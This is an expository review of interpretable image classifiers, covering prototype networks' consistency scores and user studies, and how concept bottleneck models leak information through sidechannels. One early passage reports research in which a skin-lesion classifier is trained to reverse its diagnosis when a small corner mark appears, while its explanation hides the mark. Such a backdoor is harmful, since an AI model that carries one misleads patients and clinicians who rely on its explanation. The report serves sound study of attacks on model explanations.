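*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) shows that ProtoViT, the prototype model built on a vision transformer, can keep most of its accuracy at classifying birds when all its prototypes are patches of car photographs. Replacing bird prototypes with car prototypes lowered accuracy on CUB from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best of three backbones, from 86.1% to 83.6% with the second, and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. For one least auklet, a small seabird, the model's main evidence was that the bird's eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

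Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks look interpretable but inherently are not. That goes somewhat too far. Someone had to give the model car prototypes on purpose, and users would object at once to whole cars in an explanation, though they might accept small patches of blue or black paint. A normally trained ProtoViT stores patches of birds, and some of its matches may well be sensible. But the result does show that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes make sense, because accuracy hardly depended on whether they did. Baniecki and Biecek add that concept bottleneck models are not open to the same manipulation, since their concepts come with labels.

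They also tested the second condition, on PIP-Net models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. They showed that someone who controls training can make a model reverse its diagnosis when a picture has a small mark in the corner. The explanation stays much the same and does not point to the mark. With one backbone, 91% of marked pictures changed class, and accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 0.1 points.

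### Does a prototype stay on one body part?

In the original ProtoPNet paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that the patches nearest to a prototype generally all show the same thing. For one prototype these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. But the nearest patches in a whole dataset are the ones most likely to look alike. A user with a new photograph sees its highest-scoring patch, which may be a much poorer match for the prototype.

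In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) checked each prototype on all the test photographs of its species, using CUB's 15 labelled body parts. In each photograph, they drew a box 72 pixels square around the area that best matched the prototype. The box covers about a tenth of a picture 224 pixels square. A prototype counts as consistent if the same body part, such as the beak, lies inside the box in at least 80% of the photographs. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that pass. For the stability score, they added random noise to each photograph and counted how often the box still contained exactly the same body parts.

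Only 15% to 32% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, depending on the backbone, so at least two thirds matched different body parts in different images. Its stability was only 54% to 60%. ProtoTree's consistency was even lower, at 10% to 22%, although the test may suit it less well because its prototypes do not each belong to a single species.

These scores are objective and easy to repeat, but a prototype can score well without making sense to people. The scores depend only on where the match falls in the new photograph, not on what the stored patch shows. A prototype whose stored patch showed a car headlight would be perfectly consistent if it always matched the bird's eye. A prototype can also match the head in every photograph while responding to something there that no person would pick out.

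In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) compared ProtoPNet and PIP-Net on a wider range of properties, along with a third design, ProtoPool, which lets species share prototypes. All three had the same ResNet-50 backbone, pretrained on ImageNet, and the same 7-by-7 feature grid. PIP-Net did best on most properties. Its prototypes responded to clearly different places in a picture, and they changed least when the researchers altered brightness, colour and sharpness together. This stability comes partly from PIP-Net's training, which uses altered copies of each photograph.

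No design did well on body parts. Schlinge and colleagues used a variant of the consistency score and found generally low scores, with PIP-Net only slightly ahead. They note that PIP-Net had looked much better in its original evaluation, which used the purity score and considered only the ten nearest training images for each prototype. This partly reconciles Chen and colleagues' claim with the later tests, because a prototype often has a clear meaning in its ten best matches but loses it over the rest of the dataset.

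They also checked whether the similarity score depends only on the highlighted region. They added noise everywhere else and measured how much the score changed. The change should be small if the highlight covers everything relevant. The results were mixed for all three designs. The highlights were most accurate for PIP-Net, while ProtoPNet's scores also depended on parts of the picture outside the highlights. Removing the ProtoPNet prototypes that seemed to show background lowered its accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%, which suggests that the network had been using them.

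### What people did with the explanations

A prototype that doesn't consistently match the same part of an object might still help someone decide whether to believe a prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk. It compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with Grad-CAM and BagNet, which both highlight regions of the image. Grad-CAM does so for an ordinary black box after training, while BagNet is an inherently interpretable model that adds up evidence from many small regions.

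In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four candidate predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species names so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge of birds. The last column below covers photographs that the model had classified correctly.

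| Explanation, on CUB | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Right choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (black box) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People tended to believe a prediction that came with an explanation, whether or not the prediction was right. ProtoPNet best helped them tell the difference, as they accepted its correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 5 points for Grad-CAM and 3 for ProtoTree. The help was still modest. If a ProtoPNet classified 80 of 100 birds correctly, participants would accept 59 of the correct predictions and 11 of the wrong ones at these rates. About 85% of the predictions they accepted would be right, compared with 80% if they accepted them all, but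 they would reject 21 correct predictions along with 9 wrong ones.

In the distinction task, people did better with Grad-CAM, an explanation added to a black box, than with either prototype network. This is some evidence against the view that models should explain themselves, but it covers only cases in which the model was right. When the model was wrong, people who used Grad-CAM found the correct species 26.4% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Kim and colleagues did not run the distinction task on the prototype networks' wrong predictions.

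They also had participants rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, practically zero, and for ProtoPNet they found no significant correlation. Hoffmann and colleagues had warned of this gap between human and model judgments of similarity, and here it appeared in ordinary photographs without added noise. Participants probably understood ProtoTree's branching structure, because they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly.

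Davoodi and colleagues object that fine-grained ratings of a vague idea like similarity are unreliable because people use such scales differently. They also point out that HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by species, whereas a prototype network weighs all its prototypes together by score. The first objection weakens the evidence from the correlations. The second is accurate, but showing the scores would let participants pick the candidate with the highest total without looking at the pictures, so the study would no longer test whether they understood the prototypes.

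The simplifications may have hurt ProtoTree more. In pilot studies, people found its full explanations overwhelming, so participants saw most of the path already decided and made only the last two decisions. But if the full explanations are too long for people to use, that is also evidence that ProtoTree is hard to interpret.

Kim and colleagues say that bird experts would have been better judges than online workers. Specialists may benefit more from prototypes, but HIVE did not test this.

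At the end of each study, participants stated how accurate a black box would have to be before they would choose it over the model with explanations. On average they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. Most of the accuracy gaps between prototype networks and matched black boxes are smaller than that, so by this standard many people would accept the loss. But the explanations had just led participants to believe more than half of the wrong predictions, so their answers are better evidence of how much people like explanations than of how useful the explanations are.

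### Repairing the prototypes

One response is to display prototypes better. ProtoPNet chooses which region to highlight by enlarging a coarse similarity map to the size of the photograph, which assumes that each cell of the map depends only on the part of the picture beneath it. Schlinge and colleagues instead traced each score back through the network to the pixels. Other researchers show several patches for each prototype rather than one, so that users can work out what the patches have in common. A user who sees a head and a wing side by side, for example, will know that the prototype mixes them. These changes make the explanation more accurate but do not change the prototype itself.

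Another response is to train for consistency. Huang and colleagues first revised ProtoPNet by changing the similarity function, pushing the prototypes of each species apart and choosing new settings. They then removed a conflict that distorts what ProtoPNet's prototypes learn. For example, a chipping sparrow's wing prototype should match chipping sparrows but not field sparrows, although their wings are almost identical. The new model avoids this conflict by computing each species' score from only that species' prototypes. It also makes the pattern of similarities between positions in the final feature grid match that of an early layer, where each position still corresponds to a small area of the picture.

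On ResNet-34, 52.9% of the revised ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, up from 15.1% for the original. Two new components raised this further: restricting each score to the species' own prototypes brought it to 67.5%, and aligning the grid brought it to 70.6%. Most of the gain came from the revision. Accuracy also rose at every step, from 79.2% for the original ProtoPNet to 82.3%, 83.6% and 84.0%. None of the training used the body-part labels against which consistency was measured.

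The third response is to let users correct the prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, which splits a PIP-Net prototype that mixes two things, such as throats and heads. The method first searches for prototypes whose patches fall into clearly separate clusters, so that the user doesn't have to look through hundreds of them. The user sorts some of a prototype's patches into two groups. The method copies the prototype and trains one copy on each group, keeping the backbone and all other prototypes frozen.

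Michalski and colleagues also ran a user study with photographs of birds, cars and pets, and report that splitting made prototypes more consistent without reducing accuracy. Participants judged whether a prototype was mixed, chose the two groups to split it into, and then judged the new prototypes. This is direct evidence that people see the improvement. It also fits the idea that interpretability depends on the user, since two people may want to split a prototype differently. But participants did not have to decide whether a prediction was right, so the study does not show whether cleaner prototypes would have helped HIVE's participants. Each split also adds a prototype, making the model slightly larger.

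### Do the more accurate designs do better?

Accuracy and interpretability improve together only if the designs that classify more birds correctly also do better on these tests. They do better on the body-part scores. The table gives Huang and colleagues' results for one backbone, ResNet-34. TesNet is another successor to ProtoPNet.

| Design | Accuracy | Consistent prototypes | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
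| Black box | 82.3% | not applicable | not applicable |
| ProtoTree | 70.1% | 10.0% | 21.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 15.1% | 53.8% |
| ProtoPool | 80.3% | 32.4% | 57.6% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 81.1% | 39.9% | 57.0% |
| TesNet | 82.8% | 53.3% | 65.4% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 84.0% | 70.6% | 72.1% |

Among the prototype networks in the table, the more accurate ones are also more consistent and, with one small exception, more stable. The order is less regular on the other four backbones, but Huang and colleagues' model has the highest accuracy, consistency and stability on each. They suggest, plausibly, that a network will make mistakes if it compares the head in one photograph with the stomach in another, so keeping each prototype on the same part should improve both accuracy and consistency. Within ProtoPNet, too, species with more consistent prototypes were easier to classify,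 although a striking head could make a bird's prototypes more consistent and the bird easier to classify without one causing the other.

This is good evidence that later prototype networks improve on earlier ones in both respects, but weaker evidence that they match black boxes. The model beats the black box by 1.7 points in the table and by more on the other backbones. But the black-box accuracies are exactly those that Chen and colleagues published years earlier, so Huang's group apparently did not retrain the black boxes with its own settings. The group also designed both the scores and the winning model.

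The link between accuracy and consistency disappears when the extra accuracy comes from something other than the prototypes. ProtoTree was about 11 points more accurate with a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on iNaturalist than with a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, but its consistency was 16.4% with both. Combining five of the iNaturalist-pretrained trees raised accuracy by another five points but consistency only to 16.8%. This ensemble is more accurate than any single model in the table, but more than four fifths of its prototypes fail the consistency test.

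*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) adds prototypes to already trained classifiers that were not designed to be interpretable. On four backbones, with only three prototypes per species, its consistency scores were 4 to 9 points higher than those of earlier prototype networks, and it was more accurate than nearly all of them. If prototypes found in an ordinary black box can score this well, a high consistency score is not a benefit of building the model to be interpretable.

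Schlinge and colleagues' comparison also suggests that accuracy and interpretability can improve together. PIP-Net was the most accurate of their three designs on all four datasets, with 74.0% on CUB, where ProtoPNet had 70.2% and ProtoPool 67.3%. On CUB, about 68 of PIP-Net's prototypes responded noticeably to a typical photograph, compared with 1,348 of ProtoPNet's. But PIP-Net's highlights covered more background than ProtoPNet's, and on a simpler dataset with ten kinds of animal, 71 of its prototypes responded, compared with 16 of ProtoPNet's. All three models scored well below their published accuracies, partly because the shared setup was not the best one for any of them.

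Studies with people give the least support to the claim that interpretable models avoid the trade-off. A single ProtoTree has a published accuracy two to three points higher than ProtoPNet's, but HIVE's participants did worse with ProtoTree on both tasks. This comparison covers only two models, one of them heavily simplified for the study, so it cannot establish a pattern. A more useful experiment would give people the distinction task with either ProtoPNet or Huang and colleagues' model, both on the same backbone. If they chose the right species much more often with Huang and colleagues' model, the body-part scores would be measuring something that people can use.

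## How concept models regain accuracy by passing extra information

A prototype has no name, so users have to work out from pictures what it stands for. Concept bottleneck models avoid this problem by predicting attributes that people have named and labelled, but they have to predict the class from those attributes alone. Many later designs also use other information, which reaches the class prediction through a path called a sidechannel. Sidechannels usually recover the accuracy lost to this restriction, but they make the list of concepts a less complete explanation of the prediction.

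### Two predictors and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model has a concept predictor *g*, which scores the attributes, and a class predictor *f*, which predicts the species from those scores. The concept loss measures errors in the scores, and the class loss measures errors in the predicted species. Koh and colleagues tested three ways of training the two functions.

Independent training fits them separately. The class predictor learns from the true attribute labels, although it will later receive predicted ones. Sequential training fits *g* first and then trains *f* on *g*'s predictions, so that *f* can adapt to the attributes that *g* often gets wrong. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

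class loss + *λ* × sum of the concept losses,

so mistakes about the species also change how the network scores attributes. Koh and colleagues chose *λ* = 0.01 for CUB. With 112 attributes, the concept losses together then count for about as much as the class loss if each is of similar size.

The x-ray figures below are root-mean-square errors on a scale of arthritis severity from 0 to 3.

| Model | Species error on CUB | Error on knee x-rays |
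|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Concept bottleneck, sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Concept bottleneck, joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Black box | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Black box that also predicts concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The concept models lose no accuracy on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts, such as bone spurs, to decide the grade. On CUB, joint training closes almost two thirds of the gap between the sequential model and the black box. It does this by letting the species labels influence the attribute scores, which may then carry information beyond the attributes. The joint model's scores are unbounded numbers. When Koh and colleagues converted them to probabilities between 0 and 1, the error rose to 22.4%. They suspect that the conversion makes training harder. Another possible reason is that unbounded numbers can carry more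 information about the species.

The most accurate model on CUB was a black box that predicted the attributes as an additional task. Correcting an attribute in this model does not change the species prediction, because that prediction does not depend on the attribute scores. Koh and colleagues also considered adding a direct path from the image to the species to make up for missing concepts. They warned that a person could then no longer cleanly correct a single concept, because the direct path might also use that concept in a way the person could not see.

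### Two vectors for each concept

The simplest sidechannel is a set of unlabelled numbers placed next to the concept scores. Researchers call this a hybrid model, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes the added numbers as a direct route for information about the task. When a birdwatcher corrects the score for "red crown", the unlabelled numbers don't change. If those numbers already identify the species, the model's prediction may stay the same despite the correction.

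Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, wanted to pass on more information without losing the ability to correct concepts. The paper's subtitle is "Beyond the Accuracy-Explainability Trade-Off". Their model, CEM, computes two vectors from the image for each concept: *v*⁺, which represents the concept as present, and *v*⁻, which represents it as absent. A small layer, shared by all concepts, turns each pair into a probability *p* that the concept is present. CEM then mixes the two vectors,

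*p* · *v*⁺ + (1 − *p*) · *v*⁻,

and a linear layer predicts the class from the mixed vectors of all concepts. Each vector has 16 numbers in the CUB version, so the linear layer receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

As an invented example, suppose CEM gives a bird *p* = 0.8 for "red crown", with the vectors *v*⁺ = (0.9, 0.2) and *v*⁻ = (0.1, 0.6). The mixture is (0.74, 0.28). If the birdwatcher confirms that the crown is red, *p* becomes 1 and CEM passes on (0.9, 0.2). A correction therefore replaces the whole vector, whereas in a hybrid model it changes one number among many.

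But *v*⁺ and *v*⁻ depend on the photograph. A second bird with the same *p* of 0.8 might have *v*⁺ = (0.3, 0.9) and the same *v*⁻, which gives (0.26, 0.84). Someone inspecting the concept probabilities sees no difference between the two birds, but the linear layer receives different numbers and may assign them to different species.

Training also prepares CEM for corrections. For each concept, it randomly replaces *p* with the true label 25% of the time, so the class predictor often receives the vectors that a correction would produce.

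### What CEM achieved in 2022

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared CEM with a black box, a hybrid model and two ordinary concept bottlenecks, one of which rounds its concept scores to 0 or 1. The table shows three of their five tasks and leaves out the rounded version, which was the least accurate on all three. In the artificial XOR task, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The CelebA task uses photographs of celebrities and has 256 classes, one for each combination of eight yes-or-no attributes. The concept models have labels for only six of these attributes, so knowing all six still leaves four possible classes.

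| Task | Black box | Concept bottleneck | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| CUB | 73.4% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| CelebA | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

CEM matches or beats the black box on all three. Its lead on CUB is almost four points, but the black box's 73.4% is low. *Deformable ProtoPNet* lists 76.0% for a black box with the same ResNet-34 backbone, which would reduce the lead to about one point, though the two papers trained their networks differently. CEM also learned from attribute labels that the black box never received. In Koh and colleagues' experiment, such labels raised a black box's accuracy by over a point.

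The evidence for interpretability came from a new measure, the concept alignment score. To compute it, the researchers group test photographs by their vectors for one concept and check whether the photographs in each group have the same label for that concept. CEM scored 86.1 on CUB, but the black box, which had no concept training, scored 82.1, higher than the ordinary concept bottleneck's 80.8. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this happens because some concepts are present in only a few species, so a network that groups birds by species also groups them by concept. The same explanation could account for part of CEM's score, because the species determines every concept label in CUB, and a vector that encodes the species will therefore score well. They found that CEM's vectors for "has white wings" formed smaller clusters by species within the larger clusters for white and other wings.

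In another of their experiments, CEM was still 76.8% accurate with only 28 of the 112 attributes, a loss of 0.3 points. They present this as an advantage because attribute labels are expensive, and it is one for someone who only wants accuracy. But if removing three quarters of the concepts that make up the explanation barely lowers accuracy, the predictions probably did not depend much on them. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on CUB stays essentially the same without 90% of the concepts, and Saralajew and colleagues found CEM 7.2 points more accurate than a linear classifier that used only its concept scores.

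Corrections gave better but mixed results. Correcting concepts had little effect on the hybrid model's accuracy, as the argument about unlabelled numbers would suggest, but improved CEM's accuracy substantially. On CelebA, CEM also improved more than ordinary concept bottlenecks. On CUB, ordinary models with independent or joint training tended to benefit more from correct answers than CEM, although Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues claim the larger effect for CEM in their abstract. CEM was more robust to a few wrong answers, which they attribute to the "incorrect" vector still carrying information about the species. This helps protect the model against a user's mistakes, but it also means that changing a concept may not have the effect its name suggests.

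The claim that all information in CEM flows through concepts because the concept labels supervise the whole vector is too strong. The concept loss requires only that the shared layer can compute *p* from the two vectors, which can also carry anything else that helps to predict the class.

### A general formula for sidechannels

Debot and Marra count CEM's vectors as a sidechannel. Marra was also a co-author of the CEM paper, so this is partly a reassessment of his own earlier work. Their formula covers CEM, hybrid models and several other designs:

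*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*) × *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *c*, *z*).

Here *x* is the image, *c* the concepts, *z* the content of the sidechannel and *y* the class. The sum runs over all combinations of *c* and *z*. One network predicts the concepts, another predicts the sidechannel, and a class predictor combines the two. In CEM, *z* consists of the two vectors for each concept, and the sum has a single term because the networks output one definite value for *c* and one for *z*.

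Some sidechannels look much more like explanations than a list of numbers does. In one design, Concept Memory Reasoner, *z* selects a logical rule from a learned list, and the model applies that rule to the concepts. Another, Deep Concept Reasoner, writes a new rule for every image. Debot and Marra still call these sidechannels uninterpretable, because a neural network picks or writes the rule without showing why. For example, if five concepts are all present, the network could produce the rule "yes if all five are present", "yes if the first is present" or simply "yes". All three give the same answer, but the last doesn't use the concepts at all.

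They are right about the rule "yes", but treating every sidechannel as equally opaque seems too strict. Unlike a list of 1,792 numbers, a rule such as "yes if the crown is red and the wing is barred" lets a user check both conditions and judge whether the rule makes sense for woodpeckers, even without knowing why the network chose it.

### Interpretable representations and interpretable functions

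Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability in concept models. A model has representation interpretability if its predictions depend only on quantities people understand, which in these models are the concepts. It has functional interpretability if people can follow how the model gets from its concepts and sidechannel to the class, as with a linear layer, a few logical rules or a small decision tree.

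A model can have a simple prediction function or named inputs without having both. Suppose the sidechannel is a single number that already encodes the class, and a linear layer puts all its weight on that number. The function is as simple as it could be, but the only explanation for predicting "woodpecker" is that an unnamed number was high. If the sidechannel is instead empty and a deep network predicts the class from the concepts, every input has a name, but nobody can follow how the network combines them.

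By this definition, every concept bottleneck model without a sidechannel has full representation interpretability. Debot and Marra add that its concept scores must not leak other information, which is a hard condition for the jointly trained models above to meet. In their experiments, they round every concept to "yes" or "no" and prevent the class loss from changing the concept predictor.

The XOR task shows how the two kinds of interpretability can conflict. The two concepts determine the answer, but a linear layer cannot compute it from them. The model can solve the task by passing two new quantities through the sidechannel, "the first concept but not the second" and "the second but not the first". The linear layer adds these to get the right answer every time, but its weights on the original two concepts can now be zero.

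In fact, one additional number is enough. If *z* is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise, the total

*c*₁ + *c*₂ − 2*z*

is 0 when neither concept is present, 1 when exactly one is, and 0 again when both are. With a threshold of 0.5, the layer gets all four cases right. The sidechannel has done part of the reasoning that the linear layer could not do, and a user who sees only the concepts and their weights will not find it there.

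On XOR, the concept embedding model (CEM) was 48 points more accurate than the ordinary concept bottleneck, because its vector for one concept can depend on whether the other is present. The ordinary bottleneck had lost that accuracy because of its linear layer.

### The Sidechannel Independence Score

To measure how much a model relies on its sidechannel, Debot and Marra disable it by replacing *p*(*z* | *x*), which depends on the image, with a *p*(*z*) that is the same for every image. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs whose predicted class does not change. A score of 100% means that the concepts alone lead to the same predictions.

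In an invented example, a model has one concept, a red crown, and a sidechannel value *z* that is either 0 or 1. For one photograph, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the red crown and 0.9 to *z* = 1. The average probability of *z* = 1 over all photographs is 0.3.

| Red crown | *z* | Probability of "woodpecker" | Weight with sidechannel | Weight without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
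| Yes | 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| No | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| No | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives 0.77 with the sidechannel and 0.48 without it. At a threshold of 0.5, the prediction changes from "woodpecker" to "not a woodpecker", so this photograph lowers the score.

Researchers can only estimate the SIS from a sample of *n* inputs. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the probability of an estimate being off by *ε* or more is at most 2 · exp(−2*nε*²). They give the example of a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 62%. This is a mistake. Setting the bound equal to 0.05 gives

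*ε* = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043,

so the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. An interval of ±2 points would require about 4,600 inputs. Even the usual normal approximation, which is less cautious, gives ±3 points for 1,000.

The score is easy to understand, but on yes-or-no tasks it tends to be high even when a model depends on its sidechannel. If a model answers "yes" for 80% of faces with its sidechannel and for every face without it, the SIS is 80%, even though the model cannot tell any faces apart without the sidechannel. The score can also be too low. Unless they have trained the model for this test, Debot and Marra disable a sidechannel that carries vectors by inserting the average vector. A model that has never received such a vector may change its prediction because the input is unfamiliar.

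Other measures can miss a sidechannel entirely. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the class than the true concepts do. CEM leaked almost twice as much as an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 against 0.052, in a single training run. A third design, ECBM, scored close to the ideal of zero because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the class from the image.

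Debot and Marra point out that a model may readily change its answer when someone corrects a concept and still take much of its evidence from the sidechannel, so responsiveness to corrections does not measure how much the model relies on the sidechannel. They also reject an earlier measure, the completeness score, which estimates how much of the information used for the prediction is present in the concepts. In the XOR example, the concepts contain all of that information, so the score is perfect even if the linear layer gives the concepts no weight.

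### Training models to rely on their concepts

Debot and Marra also turned the idea behind the SIS into a penalty. During training, the model makes each prediction with and without its sidechannel, and the loss increases with the difference between the two. A weight *β* sets the penalty's strength. At *β* = 0, the model uses the sidechannel whenever it helps accuracy, and at high values it comes close to an ordinary concept bottleneck.

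The experiments tested five designs on two datasets. On CelebA, which has 200,000 faces, the models predicted whether a person was male, young or attractive from the remaining attributes, which do not fully determine the answers. On MNIST-Addition, the models saw two handwritten digits and predicted their sum. The concepts in this task are the two digits, which completely determine the sum.

Without the penalty, the models had low independence scores on both datasets. Even on MNIST-Addition, this included designs whose class predictor is a neural network that could have computed the sum from the digits. Training for accuracy does not favor a concept over an equally useful unnamed number, so a model's use of its sidechannel does not show that the sidechannel is necessary.

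The clearest result on CelebA comes from a model with a linear layer over the concepts and the sidechannel. It was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% accurate with it. For predicting whether a person was young, many of the largest weights in the unpenalised model belonged to unnamed sidechannel numbers. In the penalised model, they belonged to attributes such as grey hair, and the total weight had shifted strongly towards the concepts. The penalty improved the explanation with almost no loss of accuracy. However, Debot and Marra plot independence scores rather than tabulating them, so it is unclear how much the penalty reduced this model's reliance on its sidechannel.

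On MNIST-Addition, the results depended on the class predictor. Designs with a neural network as the predictor kept their high accuracy while relying almost entirely on the concepts. The linear model could be accurate or independent of its sidechannel, but not both. Concept Memory Reasoner had the same problem, although a set of rules can in principle express addition. When Debot and Marra gave it rules extracted from decision trees, it came close to perfect on both accuracy and independence. Its apparent trade-off therefore came from failing to learn good rules.

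Debot and Marra also compared the penalty with two earlier ways of encouraging a model to use its concepts. One switches off the sidechannel at random during training. The other trains the concepts to predict the class on their own and lets the sidechannel supply only a correction. Both increased the independence score by less than the penalty did. This is to be expected, because Debot and Marra designed both the penalty and the score, and the penalty targets almost exactly what the score measures. Penalised models also responded better when someone corrected their concepts, which is a more independent sign of progress.

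### When the price is small and when it is large

Removing the sidechannel reduces accuracy only slightly when the concepts determine the class and the class predictor can compute it from them. Neural networks on MNIST-Addition meet both conditions. The loss can also be small when the concepts are incomplete but contain most of what the model can learn about the answer, which seems to be the case for the three questions about CelebA faces.

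If the concepts are sufficient but the class predictor is too simple, the model can lose a lot of accuracy, as with XOR. Designers can then keep the linear layer and accept a sidechannel, or use a more complicated function without one. Both choices reduce interpretability, though a small tree or a few good rules may reduce it very little.

Some of the loss on MNIST-Addition even comes from the form of the output. Debot and Marra's linear model treats each possible sum as a separate yes-or-no question. For the digits 0 and 1, the question "is the sum 1?" is exactly XOR, so the linear layer must fail. But a linear layer that simply picks the sum with the highest score could add correctly. If it gives each possible sum *s* the score

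2*s* × (first digit + second digit) − *s*²,

then the digits 3 and 5 give 63 for a sum of 7, 64 for 8 and 63 for 9. The correct sum always scores highest, without a sidechannel or a more complicated function.

The same reasoning applies to CUB, where the model also picks the highest score. A linear layer can score each species by doubling the number of attributes that the bird shares with it and subtracting the number that the species has. A bird with 30 attributes scores 60 − 30 = 30 for its own species. A similar species that has 32 attributes and shares 28 of them scores only 56 − 32 = 24. If no two species have identical attribute labels, the correct species always scores highest, so the linear layer need not reduce accuracy on CUB when it receives the true labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also describe the 112 attributes as a complete description of the task. A sidechannel therefore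 helps on CUB mainly because networks make mistakes when they predict the attributes. Debot and Marra did not test CUB, so their work does not show how much the penalty would reduce accuracy on this standard benchmark.

The trade-off is hardest to avoid when the concepts omit something important, as in the 256-class version of CelebA. A class predictor can recover the two missing attributes from the other six only if they are correlated. Otherwise, designers have to add concepts, accept lower accuracy or keep a sidechannel. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) found more leakage in CEM than in ordinary concept bottlenecks, and suggests that leakage may sometimes be a healthy by-product of richer concept representations. That view is reasonable for a user who mainly wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, but less convincing for someone who needs to know why the model made a particular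 prediction.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps the sidechannel but updates it when someone corrects a concept, using learned relationships between the sidechannel's numbers and the concepts. Suppose a sidechannel number and the score for "red crown" are both measured in standard deviations and have a correlation of 0.6. If a birdwatcher raises the crown score from −1 to +1, the expected value of the sidechannel number rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. This addresses Koh and colleagues' warning that a direct path could keep using the old value of a corrected concept. However, the birdwatcher still cannot tell what the sidechannel number means.

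## Where the accuracy of concept scores comes from

A concept model without a sidechannel can still use information that its concepts do not express, because the exact scores can encode it. In the earlier example of four species, the true concepts cannot separate A from B, which limits accuracy to 75%. Suppose that both species have a red crown, and that the network scores "red crown" at 0.81 for every bird of species A and at 0.83 for every bird of species B. A person would read both scores as meaning that the crown is very probably red, but a class predictor with a threshold of 0.82 can tell A from B every time and reach 100% accuracy. Rounding the scores to yes or no would reduce accuracy to 75% again.

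This is leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

*H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

where *ĉ* stands for the scores, *c* for the yes-or-no concepts, and *H* for the uncertainty about the class *y* that remains, in bits. Here the yes-or-no concepts leave one bit of uncertainty for the half of the birds that belong to A or B and none for the rest, which averages 0.5 bits. The scores remove all of it, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

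If the network computes the score from features of the whole bird, the difference between 0.81 and 0.83 could come from a longer bill rather than the crown.

### The early demonstrations

Koh and colleagues' joint training rewards a network for encoding species information in its scores, but leakage also occurs without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", without showing it any odd-or-even labels. The true answer for both concepts was always no, so it gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network predicted this from the two scores with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

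This happens because a score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between yes and no. A 9 may get a slightly higher score for "4" than a 0 does because it looks more like a 4, although neither is a 4. Two such scores therefore contain some information about which digit is in the picture. Mahinpei's group found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, leaked information in this way, and that leakage increased with the number of concepts.

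Rounding the scores is the obvious solution. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding lowered accuracy to about 50% on artificial data with uninformative concepts, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding does not fully solve the problem, because a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can also capture a good deal about simple images.

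Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have contained information about the third number.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same on real x-rays. They trained models to grade arthritis from a single concept at a time. The true value of the tenth concept predicted the grade with an error of 0.80, but a jointly trained model that used only its own score for that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. Models trained in separate stages had errors much closer to those obtained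 from the true concept values.

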